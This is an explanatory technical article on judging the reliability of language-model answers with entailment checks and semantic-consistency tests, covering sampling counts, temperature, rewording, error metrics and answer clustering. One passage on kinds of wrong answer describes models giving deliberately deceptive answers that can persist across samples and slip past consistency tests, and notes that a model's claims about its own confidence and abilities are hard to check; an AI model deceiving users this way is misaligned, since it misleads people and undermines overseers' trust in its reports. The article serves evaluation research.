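# Entailment checks and answer-consistency tests for judging whether a language model's answers are reliable

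## What the two checks ask, and how their errors are counted

Large language models write fluently whether their answers are right or wrong, so researchers have built automatic tests that estimate how far to trust a given answer. Two kinds are in wide use. An entailment check tests whether a text, such as a drug label or a product manual, supports the answer. In a consistency test, the tester asks the model the same question several times and measures whether the answers agree in meaning, which requires no reference text. Most consistency tests judge this agreement with the same kind of model that performs entailment checks.

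### Why one question gets several answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text it has written so far. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after "The capital of Australia is" the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. About one run in five will then name Sydney, even though the question is the same each time. Each draw also affects the probabilities of later tokens, so a model that has written "Sydney" is likely to continue with a sentence about Sydney. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

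The random seed is a number that fixes the outcome of the random draws, and the temperature controls how random they are. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely next token. At higher temperatures, less likely tokens have a greater chance of being picked. An answer drawn at random in this way is called a sample. A user who asks once sees one sample and learns almost nothing about the other answers the model might have given. A consistency test tries to provide that information.

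### Entailment and its three labels

Text A entails text B when a person who reads A would conclude that B is very probably true. This definition comes from a series of public contests for entailment systems. It assumes a common understanding of language and ordinary background knowledge, according to the guidelines for one of the contests, NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011).

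An entailment model takes an ordered pair of texts and labels it entailment, contradiction or neutral. The standard illustration comes from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which collected some 570,000 labelled pairs by giving people a photo caption and asking for new captions to go with it. The caption "Two dogs are running through a field" entails that there are animals outdoors, contradicts the statement that the pets are sitting on a couch, and is neutral towards the statement that some puppies are running to catch a stick, which may or may not be true. The order of the pair matters because animals outdoors need not be running dogs. Consistency tests count two texts as having the same meaning when each entails the other, a relation called two-way entailment.

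People do not always agree on the label. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs. All five matched for 58% of the pairs, and at least three matched for 98%. Agreement was lowest on neutral. Some disagreement arises because it is unclear whether both texts describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic" if both sentences are about one event, but the pair is neutral if they are about two. This problem usually doesn't arise with two answers to the same question, because the question fixes the event.

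Entailment in this sense is looser than logical entailment, where B must be true in every possible case where A is true. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, give the example of a report that most of the passengers in a crash survived. Readers conclude that some died, although the report would still be true if everyone had lived. Readers also conclude from "There are Algerians in Paris" that there are Algerians in France, although the sentence doesn't say that Paris is in France.

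In another respect, textual entailment is narrower than logical entailment. A difficult theorem follows from its axioms, but the axioms do not textually entail it, because no ordinary reader would infer it from them, even if each step of the proof is obvious. Korman and colleagues conclude that when one text entails a second and the second entails a third, the first does not reliably entail the third. This is a problem for any procedure that groups answers by comparing each with only one member of a group. They also show that extra text can cancel an entailment, as when "But not really" follows a sentence about a happy tree. When answers are checked against documents, a passage cut one sentence short may therefore support an answer that the full passage does not.

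Researchers also disagree about whether "very probably" is the right standard. Someone who buys one ticket in a million-ticket raffle has very probably lost, but the purchase alone doesn't settle who won. Korman and colleagues would therefore require that a reader be justified in inferring B itself, not merely that B is likely. Training data for entailment models has been produced under different standards. The contests used "most likely true", while Bowman and colleagues asked their writers for captions that were definitely true.

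### True, supported and stable

An answer is true when it matches the facts, supported when a given source text entails it, and stable when the model gives an answer with the same meaning in nearly every sample. An entailment check measures support, and a consistency test measures stability. Users mostly want truth, which neither test measures directly, and in practice an answer can have some of these properties without the others.

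An answer can be supported by a text and still be false. For example, the sentence "The moon is made of green cheese" entails the false answer that the moon is made of cheese. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out that when a system fetches documents for a model to answer from, the model may accurately cite a document that is wrong, giving a wrong answer with a correct citation. The paper also distinguishes a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from one that reflects how the model reached the answer. An entailment check can establish only that the document supports the statement. An answer can also be true without support. Canberra is the capital of Australia, but a text about Australian rivers may well not entail that.

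A stable answer can be false. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give the example of asking how many goals Lionel Messi has scored this year. The right answer changes as the season goes on, while a model with no access to current news keeps giving whatever its training data suggested. A stable answer can also lack support, for instance when a model ignores the document it was given and answers from memory every time. And a true, supported answer can be unstable. If a leaflet lists twenty side effects and the question asks for one of them, ten samples may name ten different effects, all correct.

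### Kinds of wrong answer

Which check can detect an error depends on how the error arises. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on one mutant form of the protein KRAS. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutant. They call such errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary because they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. A blog post of the same title by OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, describes the key test as asking again with another seed to see whether the answer changes, which is what a consistency test does. An entailment check would also expose the G12D answer if the tester has a text that names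 the drug's target.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" differently from Farquhar's paper, reserving it for a confident error that cannot be corrected by rewording the question or changing the instructions or sampling settings. By that definition, the sotorasib error is a "semantic illusion" rather than a confabulation, because the model gives the right answer on some runs. The two senses are nearly opposite, but a model that gives a different wrong answer each time and never the right one may confabulate in both. Farquhar's sense matches what a consistency test measures. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so an author's name doesn't show which sense a paper uses. "Hallucination" is used even less consistently. Kim and colleagues examined papers with that word in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined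 it as a confident or plausible error.

A repeated error is a wrong answer that the model gives, with the same meaning, in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took the model's temperature-zero answer, drew 15 further samples, and counted a wrong answer as repeated only if all 16 were equivalent by two-way entailment. Popular misconceptions and outdated facts in the training data are likely causes. Because the samples all agree, a consistency test performs at or near chance level on these errors. An entailment check can catch them if the source text is right on that point.

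It is harder to say which check will catch a reasoning failure. If a model makes an error at a different step on each run, its answers will vary, and a consistency test can detect that. The test will miss a systematic fault, such as always applying a percentage to the wrong total, because the model makes the same mistake each time. An entailment check works well if the source text states the result. If the text gives only the figures needed to work it out, the entailment model has to redo the reasoning, and may fail to recognise a correct answer as supported or a wrong one as unsupported.

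Deliberate deception differs from all of these in its origin. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) defines a deceptive answer as one that systematically misleads to serve some aim other than informing the user, and finds that models often report low belief in their own deceptive answers when asked to rate them. Deception also differs from falsehood. *HACK* (2025) repeats an older distinction between dishonesty, where an answer departs from what the model holds to be true, and untruthfulness, where the answer is factually wrong. Neither check detects motive. A model that misleads on purpose can do so in every sample, so a consistency test may not flag it. An entailment check may expose a false statement about the world, but it needs a text that covers the subject, and *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists several subjects for which a suitable text will seldom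 exist, including the model's own confidence, reasoning and abilities.

### Counting the errors

Both checks normally give each answer a risk score, and the tester flags every answer whose score reaches a chosen threshold. To measure how well this works, someone must first grade a set of answers as right or wrong by other means, usually by comparing them with reference answers. Mistakes in that grading affect all the measures below.

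The base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Rejection accuracy is the share of answers that are right among those left after the system withholds the riskiest ones.

AUROC summarises the scores without any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than random scores. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold changes, but on a small set AUROC can be computed without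 it.

Here are five answers with invented risk scores. Each score is the share of ten further samples that disagree in meaning with the answer.

| Question | Answer | Grade | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the target of sotorasib? | KRAS G12D | wrong | 0.6 |
| When did the broadcaster BSkyB launch its digital service? | 1 October 1998 | right | 0.4 |
| Which sector of construction builds refineries? | Industrial | right | 0.1 |
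| Which country has fado as its national music? | Portugal | right | 0.0 |
| How many goals has Messi scored this year? | An outdated figure | wrong | 0.0 |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. The sotorasib answer scores higher than all three right answers, which gives 3 points. The Messi answer scores below the BSkyB and construction answers and ties with the fado answer, which gives half a point. The AUROC is therefore 3.5 divided by 6, or 0.58, barely above chance. Without the Messi question, it would be 3 divided by 3, or 1. Because one repeated error can lower the AUROC this much, the figure means little unless we know what kinds of error were in the test set.

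With the threshold at 0.3, the test flags the sotorasib and BSkyB answers. It catches one of the two wrong answers, a detection rate of 50%, and flags one of the three right answers, a false-alarm rate of 33%. One of the two flagged answers is wrong, so precision is 50%. Two of the five answers are wrong, so the base rate is 40%. Rejection accuracy is 60% when all five answers are kept, rises to 75% when the system refuses the sotorasib question, and falls to 67% when it also refuses the BSkyB question, because that answer was right.

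Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, their measure of disagreement in meaning, over 30 combinations of model and task. This means that in about four out of five pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer got the higher risk score. A user cannot judge how much to believe a flag from AUROC alone, because precision depends heavily on the base rate of wrong answers. Suppose a test with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% is applied to 1,000 answers. If 300 are wrong, it flags 240 wrong answers and 140 right ones, for a precision of 63%. If only 100 are wrong, it flags 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones, and precision drops to 31%. Both base rates are plausible. When Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of little-known people, 45 of 150 factual claims (30%) were false. A stronger model on easier questions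 will make fewer errors, so a larger share of the same test's flags will be false alarms.

### Which check to start with

The choice of test depends first on whether a trusted source text covers the questions users will ask. If one does, an entailment check is the place to start, since it can detect a wrong answer however often the model repeats it. Any errors in the text, however, will carry over into the check's results. If there is no such text, the remaining option is a consistency test, which needs only the model's own answers and a way to compare them. It can flag confabulations, but an answer that passes may still be a repeated error.

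## Drawing the repeated answers

To run a consistency test, the tester has to decide how many answers to draw, at what temperature, and whether to word the question the same way each time. These choices affect how much the answers disagree, so the same model can appear consistent on a question under one setup but not under another.

### How many samples

A small number of samples tends to miss the model's rarer answers. If a rival answer has probability p, the chance that N independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^N. For a rival with probability 0.1, this chance is 0.59 with five samples, 0.35 with ten and 0.12 with twenty, and it takes 29 samples to bring it below 5%. If ten samples all agree, they rule out, at 95% confidence, only rivals with a combined probability above 26%. With five samples, that threshold rises to 45%.

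If the sampled answers miss a rare meaning, the model looks more certain than it is, because the test assigns that meaning's probability to the meanings that did appear. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), McCabe, Melamed and colleagues measured this effect by drawing 100 answers per question from five open models of up to 12 billion parameters. They treated the semantic entropy of all 100 answers as the true value and found that ten answers underestimated it on average. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers, and that number is still common.

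The shortfall is largest for questions with many possible answers. Some of these questions score zero, the same as questions to which the model really has only one answer. A shortfall that was the same for every question would do little harm, since the riskier answers would still get the higher scores.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, tested how the number of samples affects detection, using three models on four question sets. Averaged over the twelve combinations, the usual count-based semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.68 with two samples and 0.76 with five. Each further sample probably adds less than the one before. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found such diminishing returns in a different task, averaging repeated verdicts on whether content breaks a rule.

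### Estimating the meanings that went unseen

Ecologists face the same problem when they count species from a small catch, and the standard remedy comes from their field. Suppose we set aside one of N samples. If its meaning appears nowhere else in the set, it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other N − 1. So the share of samples that are alone in their meaning cluster, n1/N, estimates the chance that the next sample will bring a new meaning. This is the Good-Turing estimate. If the samples fall into K clusters, dividing K by 1 − n1/N gives an estimate of how many clusters there are in total:

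KN / (N − n1)

For example, if ten samples form clusters of six, two, one and one, then K is 4 and n1 is 2. The estimated chance of a new meaning is 20%, and the estimated number of clusters is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5, so the samples have probably missed one meaning. The division assumes that unseen clusters are about as probable as the seen ones. They are usually rarer, so the true number may well be higher.

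The formula divides by zero when every sample is alone in its cluster. McCabe and colleagues therefore add a second estimate of the number of clusters, which they compute from the entailment model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no outputs. Their hybrid takes the larger of the two, or the second alone where the first is undefined.

Both corrections were tested on four question sets, again comparing ten samples with 100. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and question set, the mean squared error of the entropy was 1.04 without correction, 0.70 with the Good-Turing correction and 0.51 with the hybrid. The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20. The gain was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each, where the hybrid cut the error for Mistral-7B from 2.04 to 0.73.

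The corrections also helped find wrong answers. The hybrid entropy ranked above the other entropy estimates, and the hybrid's estimated number of clusters, used alone as a risk score, ranked higher still.

Two of the same researchers, McCabe and Huang (2026), have since proposed another estimator in *SENECA*. It starts from a guess m at the total probability of the unseen meanings. It shrinks the observed frequencies to make room for m, spreads m evenly over an estimated number of unseen clusters, and calculates how much probability a sample of this size would be expected to miss. The estimate is the value of m that equals the result of this calculation. In simulations with ten samples, SENECA had the lowest average error of the methods compared whenever there were more than ten possible meanings.

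Neither Good-Turing nor SENECA helps when all the samples fall into one cluster. Good-Turing then puts the chance of a new meaning at zero, and the only solution to SENECA's equation is also zero. But another meaning with probability 0.1 still has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples. The corrections are also sensitive to errors in comparing meanings. If the entailment model misses a paraphrase and puts it in its own cluster, the formula counts it as evidence of more unseen meanings.

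### Stopping early on easy questions

With a fixed sample size, easy questions get as many samples as hard ones. Adaptive sampling instead draws answers one at a time and stops once the estimate is precise enough. Ciosek and colleagues do this with a Bayesian estimate. They use 200 training questions to form an initial belief about how many distinct meanings a question's answers are likely to have. They then update their belief about the semantic entropy after each sample and stop when the variance of that belief falls below a limit the tester sets.

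The method also uses the probability that the model assigned to each answer it wrote. If the model gave an answer a probability of 0.95, all other answers share the remaining 0.05, and one sample may be enough. If it gave the answer 0.2, most of the probability is unaccounted for, and the method keeps sampling even if the first few answers agree. The estimate can therefore stay above zero when all the sampled answers agree.

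On average, the method needed 59% of the samples to match the AUROC of the usual approach, or about six answers per question instead of ten. Much of the advantage comes from the estimate itself. Even with the number of samples fixed at two, its average AUROC was 0.75, close to the 0.76 that the usual estimate reached with five. But the tester needs the probabilities of the answers, which some commercial services don't provide. Adaptive sampling can also take longer, because the program must wait for each answer before deciding whether to draw another, while a fixed set of ten can be requested at once.

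Without those probabilities, a tester who stops whenever the first five answers agree can miss a less common answer. If the model gives a different answer 10% of the time, the first five will still agree more than half the time.

### Choosing the temperature

Before drawing a token, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the invented example of Australia's capital, Canberra had a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.2. We now assign the remaining 0.1 to Melbourne.

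| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Chance that ten samples all name Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 38% |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.2% |

Too low a temperature hides the disagreement the test is meant to find. *HACK* reports that more of the Mistral models' wrong answers looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) also found that uncertainty was harder to estimate at 0.5, and says sampling methods probably won't work at all at very low temperatures. If the temperature is too high, right answers also vary, which causes more false alarms.

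Between these extremes, the choice of temperature seems to matter less than the table suggests. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tested a small Llama model on trivia questions and found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.816 at temperature 0.6, 0.826 at 0.8 and 0.821 at 1.0. Such small differences are plausible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a lower temperature reduces disagreement on both right and wrong answers.

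The best value also varies with the model and the task. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that 0.3 was best for Llama-2-7B on questions about a given passage, while the content-moderation study found that the best value was between 0.7 and 1.0.

Some of the evidence on temperature is too noisy to support firm conclusions. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) compared the accuracy of answers for which the model's uncertainty fell at every reasoning step with that of the rest. The gap was 23 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0. The paper attributes this variation to understated uncertainty at low temperatures and added noise at high ones. But the gap follows no clear trend, and with 300 questions per temperature, the variation could easily be due to chance.

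A temperature of 1 is a reasonable default because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. McCabe et al. and Ciosek et al. both draw their samples at 1 and generate the answer they want to judge separately, at 0.1. The tester should keep the temperature fixed after setting a threshold, since the same model will get lower scores at 0.5 than at 1.

Testers can no longer choose the temperature for several commercial models. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted an error message indicating that the model accepted only the default value of 1. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests that set a temperature for that model succeed, but the setting has no effect. This is worse than an error because someone who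 compares three temperatures through such a service gets no warning that they have run the same experiment three times.

A high temperature does not always produce useful variation. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning, even when the models are uncertain. In that case, the tester can vary the question.

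### Rewording the question

Repeated samples from one prompt are all drawn from the same probabilities, which change when the prompt is reworded. A model may give the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer to another, and resampling from the first wording would not show this. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) therefore distinguishes uncertainty in the output, measured with a fixed prompt, from sensitivity to the prompt, measured by varying it.

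Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, isolated the effect of the prompt. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks and varied the prompt around each question, for instance by adding worked examples or instructions or by shuffling the options. The model's answer was the option whose text had the highest probability under the model, adjusted for length. Choosing answers this way involves no random draws, so any change in the answer came from the prompt.

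Changing the prompt barely affected overall accuracy but changed many individual answers. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, GPT-NeoX-20B got 29% of questions right, with a spread of about 0.4 percentage points between prompts, yet its answer changed with the prompt on 52% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, its answer changed on only 23%, because the model repeated many of the same errors whatever the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues also found that existing detection methods mostly track this consistency rather than correctness.

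One case concerns a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. Its instruction-trained version, Llama3-8B-Instruct, always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Reordering the options would have exposed the first model's error but not the second's.

The 52% includes every question for which any two prompts led to different answers, so testing more prompts can raise it but never lower it. The study also covers only multiple-choice questions, where shuffling the options is known to change answers. Results may differ for free-form answers.

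Kim and colleagues used free-form answers to test whether any rewording would get a model to correct its error. For each trivia question, they combined 30 paraphrases with three instructions and five sampling settings, including temperature zero. They counted an error as recoverable if at least one combination gave the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% of errors were recoverable. In another 2%, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. In the remaining 36%, it never answered correctly or expressed uncertainty.

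These shares depend heavily on the instructions. When the researchers let the model say "I don't know", unrecoverable errors fell from 36% to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Recoverable errors stayed about the same, at 64%. Much of what had looked like unrecoverable error therefore came from asking only for an answer. A tester who forbids the model to decline may be removing one of the simplest signs that an answer is unreliable.

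A model can still get a recoverable question wrong under most paraphrases. Among recoverable questions, the median share of paraphrases that led to a correct answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, since the method makes many attempts and requires only one correct answer. Some unrecoverable errors involve wrong answers that keep changing, and a consistency test can still flag these. If the model gives the same wrong answer to every rewording, the tester needs something else to check it against, such as a source text or another model's answers.

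About ten paraphrases were enough to label most questions. Labels based on ten agreed with those based on all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Changing the sampling settings added less than paraphrasing did. Llama repeated its exact text across settings only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend about ten variants at zero or low temperature. The paraphrases need checking first, because one that changes the question will produce disagreement unrelated to the model's reliability.

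A rewording test can require as little as one extra answer. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) asked an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, each question normally and then again with the answer already begun as "I am not sure but it could be". On 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, 87.5% of right answers and 45.2% of wrong ones stayed the same. Flagging every changed answer would therefore catch about 55% of the wrong answers and falsely flag 12.5% of the right ones. Beginning the answer with "It must be" changed 67% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones, so the doubtful tone may not be what makes the test work.

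### What the choices cost

Comparing the answers takes compute beyond that used to generate them. N answers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and checking entailment in both directions can take two runs of the entailment model per pair. The counts below are per question and exclude the answer being tested.

| Design | Answers to generate | Pairs to compare, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One extra answer with a set opening | 1 | 1 |
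| Five samples of one wording | 5 | 10 |
| Adaptive sampling, at the accuracy of ten samples | about 6 on average | varies by question |
| Ten samples of one wording | 10 | 45 |
| One sample from each of ten wordings | 10, plus writing and checking the wordings | 45 |
| Every combination in Kim and colleagues' first design | 450 | none, as each answer is graded against a reference |

Ten wordings with one sample each therefore take little more computation than ten samples of one wording, and they can reveal both kinds of variation. But the tester can't tell whether a disagreement came from the wording or from the random draw. Where the service allows it, setting the temperature to zero removes most of the random variation.

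Each sample costs more when the model reasons before answering. Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5's reasoning as output, at $25 per million tokens, even when it does not return the reasoning text. With a hypothetical 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each short answer, ten samples would cost about 25 cents per question, nearly all of it for reasoning that the consistency test does not compare.

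## Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing

Ten samples rarely use the same words. A program that compared them letter by letter would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as three different answers. A consistency test therefore sorts samples that mean the same thing into groups, called meaning clusters, and computes a score from them, so any mistake in the sorting affects the score.

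### The clustering algorithm

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the sorting procedure that many later studies still use:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of an existing cluster. The entailment model judges whether each of the two entails the other.
3. If both directions hold, add the answer to that cluster and go on to the next answer.
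4. If either direction fails, try the next cluster. If no cluster matches, open a new one.

Here is how it works on five invented answers to the question about sotorasib's target, with a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. KRAS G12C. | nothing | opens cluster A |
| 2. Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C. | answer 1 | joins A |
| 3. KRAS G12D. | answer 1 | opens cluster B |
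| 4. The G12C mutant of KRAS. | answer 1 | joins A |
| 5. The KRAS protein. | answers 1 and 3 | opens cluster C |

The result is one cluster of three answers and two clusters of one. Five answers form ten pairs, but the clustering took only five comparisons because each new answer is compared with only one member of each cluster. Ten answers that all agree need only 9 comparisons instead of the maximum of 45.

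The program must stop comparing an answer once it finds a match. The pseudocode published by Kuhn and colleagues omits this step, so a literal implementation would create a new cluster for every answer. The version in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* includes it.

### Why the test runs both ways and includes the question

The fifth answer shows why entailment must hold in both directions. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" both entail "the KRAS protein". If entailment in one direction counted as a match, the test would put the vague answer in the same cluster as whichever specific answer came first.

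The comparison must also include the question, because a short answer such as "Paris" is not a statement and entails nothing by itself. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question before each answer when they pass the pair to the entailment model.

Leaving the question out of the comparison is a needless risk when the answers are single words, but it may matter less when they are full sentences, since these usually repeat most of the question. McCabe and colleagues left the question out throughout their study and still got fairly good agreement with a human annotator, though they didn't report how the same model did with it included.

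### Three judges of sameness

The entailment model is usually a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with entailment labels. Kuhn and colleagues checked it against 300 hand-labelled examples from each of two question sets. It was right on 92.7% of the examples from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about 95% of those from CoQA, a set of questions about given passages.

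Entailment checks are less accurate when the answers are poorly formed. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and accuracy on 100 labelled examples fell to 61%. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many errors come from treating different answers as the same and how many from treating matching answers as different. If nine in ten pairs matched, a method that labelled every pair "same" would be 90% accurate without detecting any differences.

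A small model takes little time to run. In the running times listed in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026), semantic entropy took only 3% to 8% longer than a sampling-based entropy without clustering. Generating the answers took nearly all the time. A tester can also keep a copy of the small model, so the model used to judge the answers will not change.

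**A general language model** can judge entailment when given a prompt. Farquhar and colleagues gave the model the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first semantically entails the second. They chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because it agreed well with human raters and led to good detection. DeBERTa had slightly lower recall, so it missed more true matches.

The main advantage of a general model is that the tester can tell it which differences matter. Its main disadvantages are cost and dependence on a supplier. Ten answers that all differ can require 90 calls, two for each pair. OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, so McCabe and colleagues had to use GPT-4o-mini instead. A threshold set with one judge may not suit its replacement.

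A language model can also sort all the answers to a question into groups from a single prompt, as in *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions. The study notes that several groupings may be valid, depending on the level of detail, and it did not validate the groups on a large scale.

**Embeddings with a cut-off.** An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction. The tester counts two answers as the same if their similarity exceeds a chosen cut-off. Ten answers need only ten runs of the embedding model, because comparing the lists takes almost no computation.

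*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) argues for comparing answers by the similarity of their embeddings, because this takes less computation and because two-way entailment can reject reasonable paraphrases. In one of its examples, two correct descriptions of heating ice fail the entailment test because they give the information in a different order. Its proposed method averages the similarities over all pairs of answers, without forming clusters.

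McCabe and colleagues tested all three kinds of judge on the same set of GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions, each with more than one correct answer. One person grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers measured how often each judge matched that person's decisions about whether two answers meant the same thing. They reported results separately for questions where the person found several meanings and questions where the person found only one.

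| Judge | Agreement, several meanings | Agreement, one meaning | Model runs for ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 entailment model, without the question | 0.85 | 0.89 | up to 90, small model |
| GPT-4o-mini with a prompt | 0.84 | 0.80 | up to 90, paid calls |
| Embeddings, similarity cut-off 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 10 |
| Embeddings, cut-off 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 10 |
| Embeddings, cut-off 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 10 |
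| Embeddings, automatic grouping (HDBSCAN) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 10 |

The small entailment model did at least as well as the general one with far less computation. Embeddings came close with a strict cut-off but did much worse with a loose one, and the right cut-off may differ for another embedding model. I wouldn't give much weight to small differences, since there was only one annotator and the ranking depends on the measure. For example, embeddings with a cut-off of 0.925 were slightly ahead on questions with several meanings by the Fowlkes–Mallows index, another measure of how well two groupings match.

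### What the standard judges get wrong

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that none of these judges was built to determine whether two texts give the same answer to the question, which is what a consistency test requires. An entailment model checks whether the texts carry the same information, and an embedding model measures whether they are about similar things.

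One test of methods for comparing answers used sets of 1,000 pairs. In one set, each pair consisted of a correct answer and a copy that contradicted it because the key fact had been changed. A general embedding model still gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.91, which suggests that embeddings tend to treat answers with different meanings as equivalent. Another set paired short correct answers with much longer ones that agreed with them, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Entailment models gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29, so they tend to miss that such answers mean the same thing.

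Some of the low entailment scores may be justified, because a longer answer can contain facts that the short one doesn't entail. Hoche and colleagues assume that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This assumption ignores such differences and fails for questions with several right answers.

One solution is an encoder that reads the question together with each answer. Its training data are answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B, which a second model marked right or wrong. The encoder learns to place two right answers close together and a right and a wrong answer far apart. Like an ordinary embedding model, it needs one run per answer.

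With this encoder as the judge, the best method reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Replacing the judge while keeping the same formulas for turning agreement into a score improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons. This is good evidence that the judge limits how well consistency tests work. But a confabulating model may give several different wrong answers, and the encoder was not directly trained to tell these apart because its training pairs never included two different wrong answers.

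For short factual answers, I think a small entailment model that is given the question along with the answers is still the sensible default. A general language model is worth its cost when specialist rules determine whether two answers mean the same thing. An off-the-shelf embedding model is a poor choice if the likely errors are wrong names, dates or numbers.

### Splitting answers that agree

Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model's main answer was 1 October 1998, and the reference answer was 1998. Of the three further samples they show, two gave the full date and one gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put the two kinds of answer in separate clusters. The test then flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

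The entailment judgements were right in this case, but it was a mistake to treat a difference in precision as a disagreement. Including the question doesn't help, because "1998" still doesn't entail "1 October 1998". The difference would matter to someone who needed the exact day, so the tester has to decide how much detail users need.

One remedy is a looser rule that counts two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Farquhar and colleagues used this rule when they checked biographies with DeBERTa. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) describes the same rule with a general language model as the judge. The rule would put the two BSkyB answers in one cluster, but it would also match "the KRAS protein" with both G12C and G12D.

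Other splits come from formatting. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that entailment models often fail to recognise "20" and "twenty" as the same answer, and its remedy is to convert all numbers to digits before clustering. Refusals can also be split, since "unknown" and "not available" may not entail each other. In the biography test, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum when more than half the answers contained such a phrase.

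Even a low rate of missed matches can make a model look less certain than it is. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, and ten differently worded answers all mean the same thing. Each of the nine later answers has to match the first. If the errors are independent, there is a 37% chance that the judge will reject at least one of them. Exact duplicates should be matched without the judge, which removes some of this risk.

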